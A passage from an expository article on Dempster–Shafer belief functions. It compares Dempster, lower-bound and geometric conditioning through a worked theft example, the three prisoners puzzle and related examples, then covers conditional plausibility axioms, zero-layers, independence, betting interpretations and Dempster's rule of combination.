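| Lower-bound rule | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Geometric conditioning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under Dempster conditioning, the 0.5 on {Bob, Cal} moves to {Bob}, and the 0.2 on {Ann, Bob, Cal} moves to {Ann, Bob}. The 0.3 on {Ann} stays there. No focal set lies wholly outside H, so no mass is discarded and no rescaling is needed. Belief in {Bob} is now 0.5, although the new information concerned only Cal, because the door log's support for "Bob or Cal" becomes support for Bob once Cal is known to be innocent.

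The lower-bound rule leaves Bob's belief at zero because one compatible probability gives both shared masses to Cal. Ann then has 0.3 and Bob has 0, so Bob's probability given H is 0/0.3 = 0. If both shared masses go to Bob instead, his probability given H is 0.7. The resulting belief function has a mass of 0.3 on {Ann} and 0.7 on {Ann, Bob}.

The rise in Ann's plausibility from 0.5 to 1 shows how these two rules differ. Some compatible probabilities give the whole 0.5 to Cal, which means that if the log was using the second code table, Cal was certainly the thief. On that assumption, Cal's innocence proves that the log was not using the second table, and the case against Bob becomes much weaker. Under Dempster conditioning, Cal's innocence does not count against the second table. The chances of the tables stay the same unless a table contradicts the new information, just as they do in Shafer's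 account when a coded message arrives. Anyone who disputes that step in Shafer's account will also dispute Bob's 0.5.

Geometric conditioning keeps only {Ann} and rescales its mass from 0.3 to 1. Clearing Cal therefore makes Ann certainly guilty and rules Bob out, although the log supported "Bob or Cal" more strongly than it supported Ann. This result is very hard to accept as an account of what the evidence supports.

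More generally, Dempster conditioning gives support to an unsupported proposition A exactly when some focal set overlaps H and the overlap lies entirely in A. The lower-bound rule cannot do this if Bel(H) > 0, because A ∩ H is part of A, so its belief is also zero and the numerator is zero. Geometric conditioning keeps the belief at zero for the same reason, but it also reduces the plausibility to zero if no focal set inside H overlaps A. Dempster conditioning and the lower-bound rule always keep the plausibility of A above zero if A ∩ H was plausible beforehand.

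These changes depend on what the investigators learn. If they had cleared Ann instead of Cal, all three rules would have put the whole mass on {Bob, Cal}. Bob would then have had a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, because nothing in the log distinguishes him from Cal.

Smets (2013), in *About Updating*, describes an election in which different rules are correct in different circumstances. On Monday, each of 100 voters lists the candidates they are still considering, and on Sunday each will vote for someone on their own list. There are five candidates, a to e:

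| Voters | Candidates listed | Still available without a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | a, b, c, d | c, d |
| 22 | d, e | d, e |
| 21 | b, c, d | c, d |
| 15 | a, b, c | c |
| 8 | a, b | none |
| 5 | a | none |

On Monday, candidate c is guaranteed no votes and could receive at most 65. Then a and b die in a car accident. If the 13 voters with nobody left on their lists stay at home, c will receive between 15 (17.2%) and 65 (74.7%) of the remaining 87 votes. Dempster conditioning gives these values. Smets obtains the geometric rule by supposing that everyone who had listed a or b dies too. Only the 22 voters choosing between d and e remain, so c gets no votes.

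The lower-bound rule applies to the same lists when no candidate dies. It bounds the share of Sunday's votes for c, d or e that will go to c. That share could be zero, because the 15 voters who listed a, b and c might all choose a or b. It is at most 65/87, as before.

### Learning something that had no support

The difference between requiring Bel(H) > 0 and only Pl(H) > 0 matters whenever people learn something for which they had no evidence. Suppose that before anyone has read the log or checked an alibi, a reliable source reveals H, that the thief is Ann or Bob. The belief function is still vacuous, so H has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

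Geometric conditioning is undefined here because no focal set lies inside H, so the rule would divide 0 by 0. Dempster conditioning moves the whole mass from the five suspects to {Ann, Bob}. Ann and Bob then each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, and the other three suspects are ruled out. The investigators learn only what the source told them.

The lower-bound formula gives Ann the same values:

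Bel(Ann | H) = 0 / (0 + 1) = 0

Pl(Ann | H) = 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.

This goes beyond Fagin and Halpern's definition, because some compatible probabilities give H a probability of zero and so cannot be conditioned on it. Gong and Meng extend the rule by ignoring those probabilities and conditioning the rest. For the belief in H given H, the formula gives 0/0, but the extension gives 1, because every probability that can be conditioned on H then assigns it 1. With the extension, belief in an unsupported proposition can therefore rise from 0 to 1 under the lower-bound rule, but only if the new information leaves no plausible alternative to it.

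Geometric conditioning has the same problem even when there is plenty of evidence. With the log and the alibis, the investigators still have a belief of zero that Bob did it, although the plausibility of his guilt is 0.7. If he confesses and they accept the confession as conclusive, they cannot use geometric conditioning to update on it, whereas the other two rules make his guilt certain. None of the three rules can handle a confession from Dan, because his guilt has a plausibility of zero. *An independence concept under plausibility function* (Mastroleo and Vantaggi, 2007) uses a more general definition that covers such events and agrees with Dempster conditioning whenever Pl(H) > 0.

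Dempster conditioning and the lower-bound rule can give different results for an unsupported event. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer fights a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone tosses a fair coin. A witness to both then says that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Before the report, this proposition had a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so geometric conditioning is again undefined. Dempster conditioning gives the boxer's victory a belief and a plausibility of 1/2. The lower-bound rule gives both the boxer's victory and heads a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, even though the coin is fair.

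Gong and Meng think the right answer depends on what the witness meant. If the witness happened to see two matching results, the lower-bound values make sense, because the results could be related in any way. If the witness knew that the coin decided the fight, the boxer's chance should equal the coin's. They cite Shafer's 1985 point that conditioning requires a "protocol" stating what one could have learned as well as what one did learn.

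### The case for Dempster conditioning

For Smets, the mass on a set is support that further information can make more specific, so it has to move to whatever part of the set survives. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) makes this argument more formally, describing Dempster conditioning as the least committed way to rule out "not H" when mass may move only to subsets of the set it was on. The 0.5 on {Bob, Cal} must then either go to {Bob} or be discarded. Smets notes that the lower-bound rule does not simply move mass to subsets. Under that rule, {Ann, Bob} ends up with 0.7, of which only 0.2 came from a focal set that contained Ann.

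*Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) accepts that Dempster conditioning is hard to justify if belief and plausibility are bounds on a probability. If belief measures certainty, however, one can derive the rule from axioms like Cox's without mentioning compatible probabilities. The paper also objects that the rule comes from a method for combining sources of equal standing, whereas in updating, new information has a different role from existing beliefs.

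In 1993 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler justified Dempster's rule of conditioning in terms of compatible probabilities. They showed that it amounts to maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the compatible probabilities that gave the observed event H its highest probability and conditions those on H. That highest probability is Pl(H). Among the probabilities that reach it, the highest value of P(A ∩ H) is Pl(A ∩ H). Dividing Pl(A ∩ H) by Pl(H) gives Dempster's formula for the plausibility of A given H.

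In the theft, "Ann or Bob" has a plausibility of 1, so maximum likelihood updating keeps only the probability functions that gave Cal zero. These must give the 0.5 to Bob but can divide the 0.2 between Ann and Bob in any way, so Bob ends up with between 0.5 and 0.7. This is a strong step, because the rule discards even a function that gave Cal 0.1, which would have made his innocence very likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about choices, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* does the same for the rival method of updating all the functions.

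### The three prisoners and the lower-bound rule

The best-known objection to Dempster conditioning is a puzzle that the statistician Persi Diaconis raised in his 1978 review of Shafer's book. Three prisoners await execution, and one of them, chosen at random, will receive a pardon. The first prisoner asks the guard to name another prisoner who will die. The guard, who never lies, names the second.

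The guard has a choice only if the first prisoner is the one pardoned, and nobody knows how he would make it. The masses are therefore 1/3 on "third pardoned, guard names second", 1/3 on "second pardoned, guard names third", and 1/3 on a set containing both ways the guard could answer if the first is pardoned. The proposition "first pardoned, guard names second" has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3. It is in Bob's position, and the rules treat it as they treated him:

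| | Belief that the first prisoner will live | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the guard speaks | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dempster conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lower-bound rule | 0 | 1/2 |
| Geometric conditioning | 0 | 0 |

By symmetry, each rule gives the same result if the guard names the third prisoner. Under Dempster conditioning, the first prisoner's belief that he will live therefore rises whatever the guard says. This can cost him money if he treats the values as betting odds. Before the guard answers, he would accept 0.35 for a ticket that pays 1 if he lives, and afterwards he would pay 0.45 to buy it back, losing 0.10 in every case. Gong and Meng trace the error to how the guard chooses when he could name either prisoner. If he then names the second with probability d, the first prisoner's chance of living, given that answer, is d/(1 + d). Dempster's 1/2 requires d = 1 if the guard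 names the second prisoner, but d = 0 if he names the third.

The lower-bound rule avoids such losses. Fagin and Halpern show that it satisfies a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if belief in A would be at least x after learning H, and at least x after learning "not H", then it is at least x already. Dempster conditioning violates this in the prisoner example, where the belief is 1/3 before the guard answers and 1/2 after either answer. But the lower-bound rule replaces the exact 1/3 with a range from 0 to 1/2 whatever the guard says, so the prisoner's opinion is certain to become less precise. The rule's ranges always contain those of Dempster conditioning, as Henry Kyburg discussed in *Bayesian and non-Bayesian evidential updating* (1987), and Gong and Meng prove that they also contain the geometric ranges.

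Another advantage of the rule is that it always produces a belief function, even though the lowest values of a set of probabilities often do not form one. Fagin and Halpern proved this, as did Lianwen Zhang and Jean-Yves Jaffray, and Jaffray also worked out the masses. However, Jaffray also showed that, except under stringent conditions, the new belief function no longer determines the set of updated probabilities, because it is compatible with others that did not come from conditioning.

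This loss of information affects later updates. In another theft with four suspects, the masses are 0.5 on {Fay}, 0.25 on {Gus, Ivy} and 0.25 on {Hal, Ivy}. If the investigators clear Hal and Ivy together, the lower-bound rule gives Fay a belief of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. If they clear Ivy first, Fay has belief 0.5 and Gus has plausibility 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. When they then clear Hal, Fay's belief is 0.5/(0.5 + 1/3) = 0.6. No single compatible probability gives both the 0.5 and the 1/3, but the belief function does not record this. Dempster conditioning gives Fay a belief of 2/3 either way. A supporter of the lower-bound rule can avoid the discrepancy by keeping the whole set of probabilities, but then no longer works with belief functions alone.

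### When the geometric rule makes sense

Diaconis asked whether geometric conditioning would handle the prisoners better. It would not, because the first prisoner would lose all hope whichever name he heard. Smets associated geometric conditioning with "focusing", which means asking about a particular class of cases without changing the evidence, rather than revising one's beliefs on new information. But Didier Dubois and Henri Prade considered the lower-bound rule the right one for focusing.

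Gong and Meng invented an opinion poll to compare the rules. The poll asks Americans whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump, and whether they identify as Democrats or Republicans. Some people skip one question or both. Among those who say they are Democrats, a third favour Clinton, a third favour Trump and a third do not say. Geometric conditioning on "Democrat" keeps only these people, so Clinton's share lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Dempster conditioning also counts everyone who skipped the party question as a Democrat, which gives a range from 2/7 to 5/7. Under the lower-bound rule, anyone who skipped that question could belong to either party, so the range is 1/6 to 5/6.

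Survey analysts often drop people who skip a question, which is reasonable if those people resemble the ones who answer. The theft investigators have no comparable sample, only one door log, and the readings that geometric conditioning discards are the only evidence connecting Bob to the crime.

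## Which function can serve as a conditional plausibility function

In probability theory, the product rule is P(A ∩ H) = P(A | H) × P(H). For example, the probability that it rains and a match is cancelled is the probability of rain times the probability of cancellation given rain. In Dempster–Shafer theory, either plausibility or belief could replace P. Plausibility satisfies the product rule under Dempster conditioning, but belief satisfies it only under geometric conditioning, the method that excluded Bob when the investigators cleared Cal.

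### Three meanings of "plausibility"

In Dempster–Shafer theory, the plausibility of A is 1 minus the belief in "not A". Arnborg and Sjödin instead use "plausibility" as in the tradition of Cox and Jaynes, where it means a degree of credibility in general, with no separate belief function. They note that the degrees could be just "true" and "false", a continuous scale, or a scale on which some values are not comparable. They work mainly with scales that rank every pair of events, because decision makers must eventually be able to call one event more plausible than another.

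Friedman and Halpern (2013), in *Plausibility Measures*, use the word more broadly still, for any function that gives each event a value from a partially ordered set, whose members need not be numbers. The contradiction gets the lowest value, ⊥, and the whole frame gets the highest, ⊤. The only other requirement is that an event be at least as plausible as any event that implies it. Probability functions, Shafer's plausibility functions and his belief functions are all "plausibility measures" in this sense. Friedman and Halpern say that their notion has no other connection to Shafer's, and attribute the shared name to a shortage of words for uncertainty. The philosopher John Welch, in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, finds only a family resemblance among the many uses of the word.

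### The axioms

Mastroleo and Vantaggi define a conditional plausibility function as a function Pl(A | H) of two events in Shafer's sense of plausibility. The event H must be non-empty, and if one can condition on two events, one can also condition on their union. The function must satisfy three axioms:

1. Pl(A | H) = Pl(A ∩ H | H).
2. For each H, the values Pl(A | H) form a plausibility function.
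3. Pl(A ∩ H | K) = Pl(A | H ∩ K) × Pl(H | K).

The first axiom means that once H is known, only the part of A inside H matters. The third axiom is the product rule, where K is what is already known. If nothing is known, K is the whole frame Ω, and the rule becomes Pl(A ∩ H) = Pl(A | H) × Pl(H).

Dempster conditioning satisfies all three axioms as long as the events learned have positive plausibility. Its formula is Pl(A | H) = Pl(A ∩ H) / Pl(H), and replacing A by A ∩ H changes nothing in it, so the first axiom holds. The second holds because the rule moves masses to non-empty subsets of H and rescales them to add up to 1, which produces a new mass function. For the third, the formula gives

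Pl(A | H ∩ K) × Pl(H | K) = [Pl(A ∩ H ∩ K) / Pl(H ∩ K)] × [Pl(H ∩ K) / Pl(K)].

The two copies of Pl(H ∩ K) cancel, leaving Pl(A ∩ H ∩ K) / Pl(K), which is Pl(A ∩ H | K). In the theft example, "Bob or Cal" has a plausibility of 0.7. Given "Bob or Cal", Bob has a plausibility of 0.7/0.7 = 1. Their product is 0.7, Bob's original plausibility.

When Pl(H) > 0, only Dempster's rule satisfies the axioms, because setting K = Ω in the third axiom and dividing by Pl(H) gives Dempster's formula. The lower-bound rule and geometric conditioning therefore fail. For example, "Ann or Bob" has a plausibility of 1, so by the third axiom, conditioning on it should leave Ann's plausibility at 0.5 and Bob's at 0.7. The lower-bound rule raises Ann's to 1, and geometric conditioning lowers Bob's to 0.

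The product rule also makes the order of learning irrelevant. Someone who conditions on K and then on H gets the same plausibilities as someone who learns "H and K" at once. The lower-bound rule lacks this property, which is why, in the four-suspect theft, Fay's belief depended on whether the investigators cleared Hal and Ivy together or one at a time.

### Why belief breaks the product rule

Suppose belief obeyed the same rule:

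Bel(A ∩ H) = Bel(A | H) × Bel(H).

If "A and H" has belief 0 and H has positive belief, the equation can hold only if Bel(A | H) = 0. An unsupported proposition would then remain unsupported whenever people learned something that already had some support.

Dempster conditioning breaks this rule in the theft. Let A be "Bob did it" and H be "Ann or Bob did it". "A and H" is simply "Bob did it", so

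Bel(A ∩ H) = 0, Bel(H) = 0.3, Bel(A | H) = 0.5.

The product on the right is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, not 0. The lower-bound rule keeps Bob's belief at zero but breaks the product rule for Ann. It gives her a belief of 0.3 given H, so the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but her original belief is 0.3.

Geometric conditioning satisfies the product rule because it defines Bel(A | H) as Bel(A ∩ H) / Bel(H). By the same division as before, it is the only rule that does so when Bel(H) > 0. However, it often treats a lack of support as exclusion, as it did with Bob.

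A defender of belief can answer that the product rule is the wrong test for support. Mastroleo and Vantaggi obtain conditional belief from conditional plausibility by duality, as Bel(A | H) = 1 − Pl(not A | H). If we rewrite the product rule for plausibility in terms of belief, it becomes

1 − Bel(A or not H) = [1 − Bel(A | H)] × [1 − Bel(not H)].

For Bob, "A or not H" means that the thief is Bob, Cal, Dan or Eve, that is, anyone but Ann. The belief in this was already 0.5 before conditioning, because of the focal set {Bob, Cal}. The belief in "not H" was zero, so the equation gives Bel(Bob | H) = 0.5. The equation uses the belief in "not Ann" rather than the belief in Bob alone, so the log's support for "not Ann" became support for Bob once the choice was between him and Ann.

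This is a good answer for Shafer's notion of support, but it means that belief cannot replace probability in the product rule. This makes sense because belief measures how far the evidence supports a proposition, while plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it open. "A and H" stays open only if H stays open and A stays open given H, so we can multiply degrees of openness. But evidence can support A given H without supporting "A and H".

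### Halpern's conditions

One might suspect that the trouble comes from multiplying numbers, and that belief would do better on another scale. Halpern (2001), in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*, sets out conditions for conditional plausibility measures of the broad kind, whose values need not be numbers. Given H, the contradiction must have the value ⊥ and the frame the value ⊤, larger events must be at least as plausible as smaller ones, and only the part of an event inside H may count. Halpern calls a measure "coherent" if it also preserves order:

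A is at most as plausible as B given H exactly when "A and H" is at most as plausible as "B and H" before H is learned.

The full condition also allows for earlier information. Plausibility under Dempster conditioning satisfies it, because the rule divides both values by the same number. Bob is more plausible than Ann before the investigators clear Cal, at 0.7 to 0.5, and remains so afterwards. Belief under Dempster conditioning does not satisfy the condition, because Ann's value stays at 0.3 while Bob's rises from 0 to 0.5, which reverses their order.

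Any coherent measure that starts from belief gives the same result as geometric conditioning, whatever scale it uses. "Ann" and "Ann or Bob" both have belief 0.3, so the measure must give them the same value once "Ann or Bob" is known. That value is ⊤, because "Ann or Bob" is then certain. "Bob" has the same belief as the contradiction, so it must get ⊥. "Bob" can gain support only if new information is allowed to change the order of beliefs.

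With sets of probabilities, too, two events can both have a lowest probability of zero but differ after conditioning. In one of Halpern's examples, a set contains only two probability functions on the answers a, b and c. One gives c probability 1, and the other gives a probability 2/3 and b probability 1/3. The lowest probability is 0 for both a and b. Suppose we learn "a or b". The first function gave this probability zero, so if we ignore that function, the lowest probabilities become 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. This violates coherence, because the two values were equal before conditioning. We could instead condition only on events to which every function in the set gives positive probability, but in some cases the only such event would be the whole frame.

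Halpern's main results concern Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. They require an "algebraic" measure, which has a multiplication-like operation and an addition-like one. The addition-like operation must give the value of "A or B" from the values of A and B when A and B are mutually exclusive. Friedman and Halpern prove that, under a slightly stronger version of this requirement, if two mutually exclusive events each have value ⊥, their union must also have value ⊥. Belief does not always meet this condition, and the case of Bob and Cal is a counterexample.

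Shafer's plausibility passes this test and keeps the multiplication of probability theory, but it has no operation like addition. Suppose the masses are 0.5 on {w, x} and 0.5 on {y, z}. Each single answer then has plausibility 0.5, but "w or x" has plausibility 0.5 while "w or y" has plausibility 1. No function of 0.5 and 0.5 can give both results. Halpern accordingly notes that neither Dempster conditioning nor the lower-bound rule makes belief functions algebraic, and leaves them out of the paper.

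Halpern's broad notion is still in use. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) models what several agents believe about an event and about one another's beliefs. It replaces each agent's conditional probabilities with a conditional plausibility measure whose values may be only partially ordered.

### Learning something that the evidence had ruled out

If H has plausibility zero, "A and H" does too, and the product rule becomes 0 = Pl(A | H) × 0. Any value of Pl(A | H) satisfies this equation, so people's initial plausibilities no longer determine what they should think after learning H.

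One response is to take conditional plausibility as the basic notion instead of calculating it from unconditional values. Bruno de Finetti and Karl Popper did this for probability, and Halpern notes that the idea seems to go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Mastroleo and Vantaggi follow de Finetti's approach. On a finite frame where one can condition on every non-empty event, a conditional plausibility function breaks down into a sequence of ordinary plausibility functions:

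1. Pl₀ is the plausibility function given the whole frame.
2. H₁ is the set of all answers that have plausibility zero under Pl₀.
3. Pl₁ is the plausibility function given H₁. It refines the judgement of the answers that Pl₀ had ruled out.
4. If Pl₁ rules out some answers in H₁, they form a smaller set H₂ with its own function Pl₂, and so on until no answers are left.

To find the plausibility of A given H, one uses the first function in the sequence that gives H a positive plausibility. If this is Plₖ, then

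Pl(A | H) = Plₖ(A ∩ H) / Plₖ(H).

Petturiti and Vantaggi (2023) prove in *The extent of partially resolving uncertainty in assessing coherent conditional plausibilities* that the conditional plausibility functions on a finite frame are in one-to-one correspondence with such sequences.

The construction works because H₁ is the largest ruled-out proposition. It would not work for belief, because there may be no largest unsupported proposition on which to build the next function.

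### When the alibis collapse

Suppose both alibis in the theft turn out to be forgeries, and the investigators become certain that the thief was Dan or Eve. The first function in the sequence assigns this event a plausibility of zero, so they need the second.

The investigators do have one further piece of evidence. A neighbour, whom they consider reliable to degree 0.6, reported seeing Dan leave the building with the stolen goods. They had set the report aside because it contradicted Dan's alibi. If the neighbour is reliable, the thief is Dan, and otherwise the report carries no information. The second layer therefore has the masses

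m₁({Dan}) = 0.6, m₁({Dan, Eve}) = 0.4.

The focal sets that include Dan have a total mass of 1, and the only one that includes Eve has a mass of 0.4. Given "Dan or Eve", the values are:

| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.6 | 1 |
| Eve | 0 | 0.4 |

The plausibility of Eve's guilt was zero before and is now 0.4, while the belief in it is still zero. The evidence neither supports her guilt nor rules it out, which was Bob's position at the start. If she confesses and the investigators accept the confession as conclusive, they can condition on it too, and the plausibility of her guilt becomes 0.4/0.4 = 1.

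The second layer is used only when the learned event has a plausibility of zero in the first. Suppose the investigators had learned that the thief was Ann or Dan. This event has a plausibility of 0.5 in the first layer because of Ann, so they would use that layer, and Dan's plausibility would be 0/0.5 = 0. While Ann remains a possible thief, the neighbour's report cannot outweigh Dan's conclusive alibi, however strong the report is.

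The first layer does not constrain the numbers in the second. Pl₀ would be the same if the neighbour were reliable to degree 0.1, or had accused Eve. Anyone who wants a complete conditional plausibility function must therefore judge what the evidence would support if things they regard as certain turned out to be false. Without the neighbour's report, the investigators could make the second layer vacuous by putting all its mass on {Dan, Eve}.

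Conditioning on "Dan or Eve" is also different from withdrawing the alibis. If the investigators learned only that the alibis were worthless, they should redo the calculation without them. The frame lists only suspects, so it contains no proposition about the alibis to condition on. Without the alibis, the 0.2 for the master-code table would go to all five suspects, and Ann, Bob and Cal would remain under suspicion.

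### How firmly a proposition is ruled out

The position of a proposition in this sequence is its zero-layer. Mastroleo and Vantaggi define it as the smallest k for which Plₖ(A) is positive, and set it to infinity for the contradiction. If L(A) stands for the zero-layer of A, the theft gives:

| Proposition | Pl₀ | Pl₁ | Zero-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
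| Dan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eve | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

A zero-layer of 0 means the proposition has positive plausibility, whether or not it has any support. Higher numbers mean the evidence rules the proposition out more firmly. In the first layer, Dan and the contradiction both have a plausibility of zero, but their zero-layers differ.

If A has a higher zero-layer than B, then on learning "A or B" one should rule A out and give B a plausibility of 1. If the two have the same finite zero-layer, both keep a positive plausibility. Two further properties are

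L(A ∪ B) = the smaller of L(A) and L(B)

L(A ∩ B) ≥ the larger of L(A) and L(B).

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, which grade how surprising a proposition would be, have the same properties. A rank of 0 means the proposition would be unsurprising. Halpern mentions a common interpretation in which rank k corresponds to a probability of about εᵏ, where ε is tiny or even infinitesimal. The probability of a rank 2 proposition is then negligible even compared with that of a rank 1 proposition.

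### Independence when plausibility is zero

Zero-layers also help to define independence. The usual definition in probability theory, P(A ∩ B) = P(A) × P(B), makes an event of probability zero independent of every event, including itself, because both sides are zero. Mastroleo and Vantaggi avoid this by adding a condition about zero-layers. They define the zero-layer of A given B as

L(A | B) = L(A ∩ B) − L(B).

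A is then independent of B if

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A | not B) = Pl(A) and L(A | B) = L(A | not B),

and if the same equations hold with "not A" in place of A.

Let A be "Dan did it" and B be "Ann or Bob did it". The plausibility of A is 0 whether the investigators learn B, "not B" or nothing, and the plausibility of "not A" is always 1. The condition on plausibilities therefore holds, although B excludes Dan. A still depends on B, because its zero-layer differs between B and "not B". Given B, A is a contradiction, so its zero-layer is infinite. Given "not B", its zero-layer is 1 − 0 = 1. Mastroleo and Vantaggi prove more generally that if one event is independent of another, all four combinations of the two events and their negations are logically possible, and that no event is independent of itself.

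Their definition of independence is not symmetric. Suppose the evidence rules out a power cut on the night of the theft, and "the alarm was on" and "the alarm was off" each have a plausibility of 2/3. If there had been a power cut, each would have a plausibility of 1/2. Learning about the alarm would not affect how firmly the evidence rules out a power cut, so the power cut is independent of the alarm. But learning of a power cut would change the plausibilities for the alarm, so the alarm is not independent of the power cut. The numbers come from an example in Mastroleo and Vantaggi's paper, with the story added here. Halpern considers independence a symmetric relation and requires the condition to hold in both directions, so under his definition the alarm and the power cut are not independent.

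When A is independent of B in Mastroleo and Vantaggi's sense, Pl(A ∩ B) = Pl(A) × Pl(B), but Bel(A ∩ B) need not equal Bel(A) × Bel(B). In another of their examples, the masses are 1/2 on A ∩ B, 1/4 on A ∪ B and 1/4 on the whole frame. A is independent of B, and A, B and A ∩ B all have a plausibility of 1. All three have a belief of 1/2, but Bel(A) × Bel(B) is 1/4.

### Prices for conditional plausibilities

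People usually judge only a few values of a conditional plausibility function, and those values may be inconsistent with each other. Petturiti and Vantaggi give five tests for whether such values can belong to a single conditional plausibility function, and prove that the tests are equivalent. One checks whether suitable masses exist, another checks whether different values would reduce the penalties for inaccuracy in every case, and a third uses bets.

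Ordinarily, a bet on a suspect pays out once everyone knows who the thief is. Petturiti and Vantaggi, following Jaffray, allow for people learning only that the answer lies in some set B. In that case, a ticket on A pays 1 if B overlaps A and nothing otherwise. They call an agent who values tickets this way "systematically optimistic".

Under the optimistic rule, plausibilities can add up to more than 1 without anyone facing a certain loss. Suppose someone buys tickets on Bob and Cal for 0.7 each. Under ordinary rules at most one ticket could pay, so the buyer would lose at least 0.4. Under the optimistic rule, both tickets pay if people learn only that the thief was Bob or Cal, and the buyer gains 0.6.

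Some prices still guarantee a loss. Petturiti and Vantaggi consider two mutually exclusive events with plausibilities of 1/4 each, whose union has a plausibility of 3/4. A person who buys a ticket on the union and sells a ticket on each event pays 0.75 and receives 0.5. Whenever the ticket on the union pays, at least one of the sold tickets also pays, so the person can never recover the 0.25 difference. The closest prices that avoid this loss are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

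A bet on A given H costs Pl(A | H), and the parties call it off if B does not overlap H. Petturiti and Vantaggi test a set of conditional bets using only the sets B that lie within the union of the conditions, so the test applies even to conditions that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose the investigators price Dan at 0.2 and Eve at 0.3, both given "Dan or Eve". If the bets went ahead, anyone who sold both at those prices would receive 0.5 and have to pay at least 1. The prices therefore fail the test, even though the investigators are certain that the bets will be called off.

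The result lets conditional plausibilities be interpreted as prices, but only by someone who accepts the optimistic rule. A bookmaker would be unlikely to pay out on Bob just because nobody had shown that it was Cal. Jaffray justified belief functions using the opposite, pessimistic rule, under which a ticket on A pays only if B lies entirely inside A. With the log and the alibis as the only evidence, tickets on Bob and Dan would both be worthless under the pessimistic rule, and only the optimistic rule would distinguish between the two men.

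Petturiti and Vantaggi also point out that their conditional plausibilities need not be the highest values of any set of conditional probabilities. In the three prisoners problem, for example, Dempster conditioning lowers the plausibility that the first prisoner will die from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. But if the probability of his death is at most 1/2 after each answer, it must also be at most 1/2 beforehand, because the earlier probability is an average of the later ones. No set of probability functions can therefore have these three plausibilities as its highest values. Anyone who keeps the product rule for plausibility must stop reading plausibility as an upper bound on probability after conditioning.

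The optimistic rule is one end of a range. *Agent Rationality Under Partially Resolving Uncertainty and the Hurwicz Criterion* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2025) studies an agent who averages the best and worst results of a gamble, weighted by a fixed index of pessimism. The paper's condition against certain loss leads to a mixture of a belief function and its plausibility function. If the agent weights both results equally, a ticket that pays 1 if Bob is guilty is worth 0.35, halfway between the belief of 0 and the plausibility of 0.7 that he is guilty. The same ticket on Dan is worth 0 at any level of pessimism.

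## Combining evidence: why a ruled-out proposition cannot return

Conditioning is for new information that people accept as certain, but most evidence is weaker. Suppose a colleague says Cal was abroad on the night of the theft, and the investigators trust the colleague to degree 0.8. They can represent the statement as a second mass function that assigns 0.8 to "not Cal" and 0.2 to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then combines this mass function with the evidence from the log and the alibis.

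### Dempster's rule

The rule pairs every focal set B of one mass function, m₁, with every focal set C of the other, m₂. Each pair contributes m₁(B) × m₂(C) to the mass of B ∩ C, the set of answers that B and C share. Some pairs share no answer. Their total is the conflict:

κ = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), where B and C run over the pairs with B ∩ C = ∅.

The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − κ, so that the masses again add up to 1. For any non-empty set A,

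m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C)] / (1 − κ), where B and C run over the pairs with B ∩ C = A.

In the criminal case that Levi criticised, the conflict κ was 0.09, the value assigned to the alibi and the circumstantial evidence both being sound. If κ = 1, nothing is left to rescale, so Dempster's rule gives no result.

The order of combination makes no difference, and combining with a vacuous belief function changes nothing. Dempster conditioning is the special case in which m₂ puts all its mass on one set. But the bodies of evidence must be independent. Combining the door log with itself would raise the belief in "Bob or Cal" from 0.5 to about 0.64, although the investigators had learned nothing new. Smets describes a less obvious case, in which two people each report a conclusion based on two witnesses, one of whom they share. Combining the reports counts the shared witness twice.

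### What new evidence can change

The colleague's statement about Cal does not conflict with the earlier evidence. The rule moves 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) of the 0.5 on {Bob, Cal} to {Bob} and leaves 0.1 on the pair. Belief in Bob's guilt rises from 0 to 0.4, although neither body of evidence alone supports it.

Any proposition A with positive plausibility could gain belief from new evidence, and strong enough evidence could raise that belief to 1. Suppose the new evidence puts all its mass on A. It conflicts only with the focal sets that do not overlap A, so the conflict is κ = 1 − Pl₁(A), which is below 1. After combination, every remaining focal set lies inside A, so the belief in A is 1.

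If Pl₁(A) = 0, every focal set B of m₁ lies outside A. Dempster's rule produces only sets of the form B ∩ C, where C is a focal set of m₂. Each of these is contained in B, so it also lies outside A. Rescaling changes the masses of these sets but creates no new ones. The plausibility of A is therefore still zero after the combination, whatever m₂ is, and it stays zero through any number of further combinations.

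For a single answer x, there is also a formula. The set B ∩ C contains x exactly when B and C both do, so

Pl({x}) = Pl₁({x}) × Pl₂({x}) / (1 − κ).

A zero in either factor makes the result zero. Belief follows no such formula, since Bob's two zeros combined to give 0.4.

Suppose the investigators have only the log and the alibis, and then find a recording of someone who looks like Dan carrying the stolen goods. They put 0.99 on {Dan} and 0.01 on the whole frame. The 0.99 conflicts with every earlier focal set, so the rule discards it. The 0.01 multiplies each earlier mass, and dividing by 1 − 0.99 restores those masses exactly, so all five suspects keep the belief and plausibility they had before the recording. Zero-layers would let the investigators reconsider Dan, but only once they are certain that Ann, Bob and Cal are innocent.

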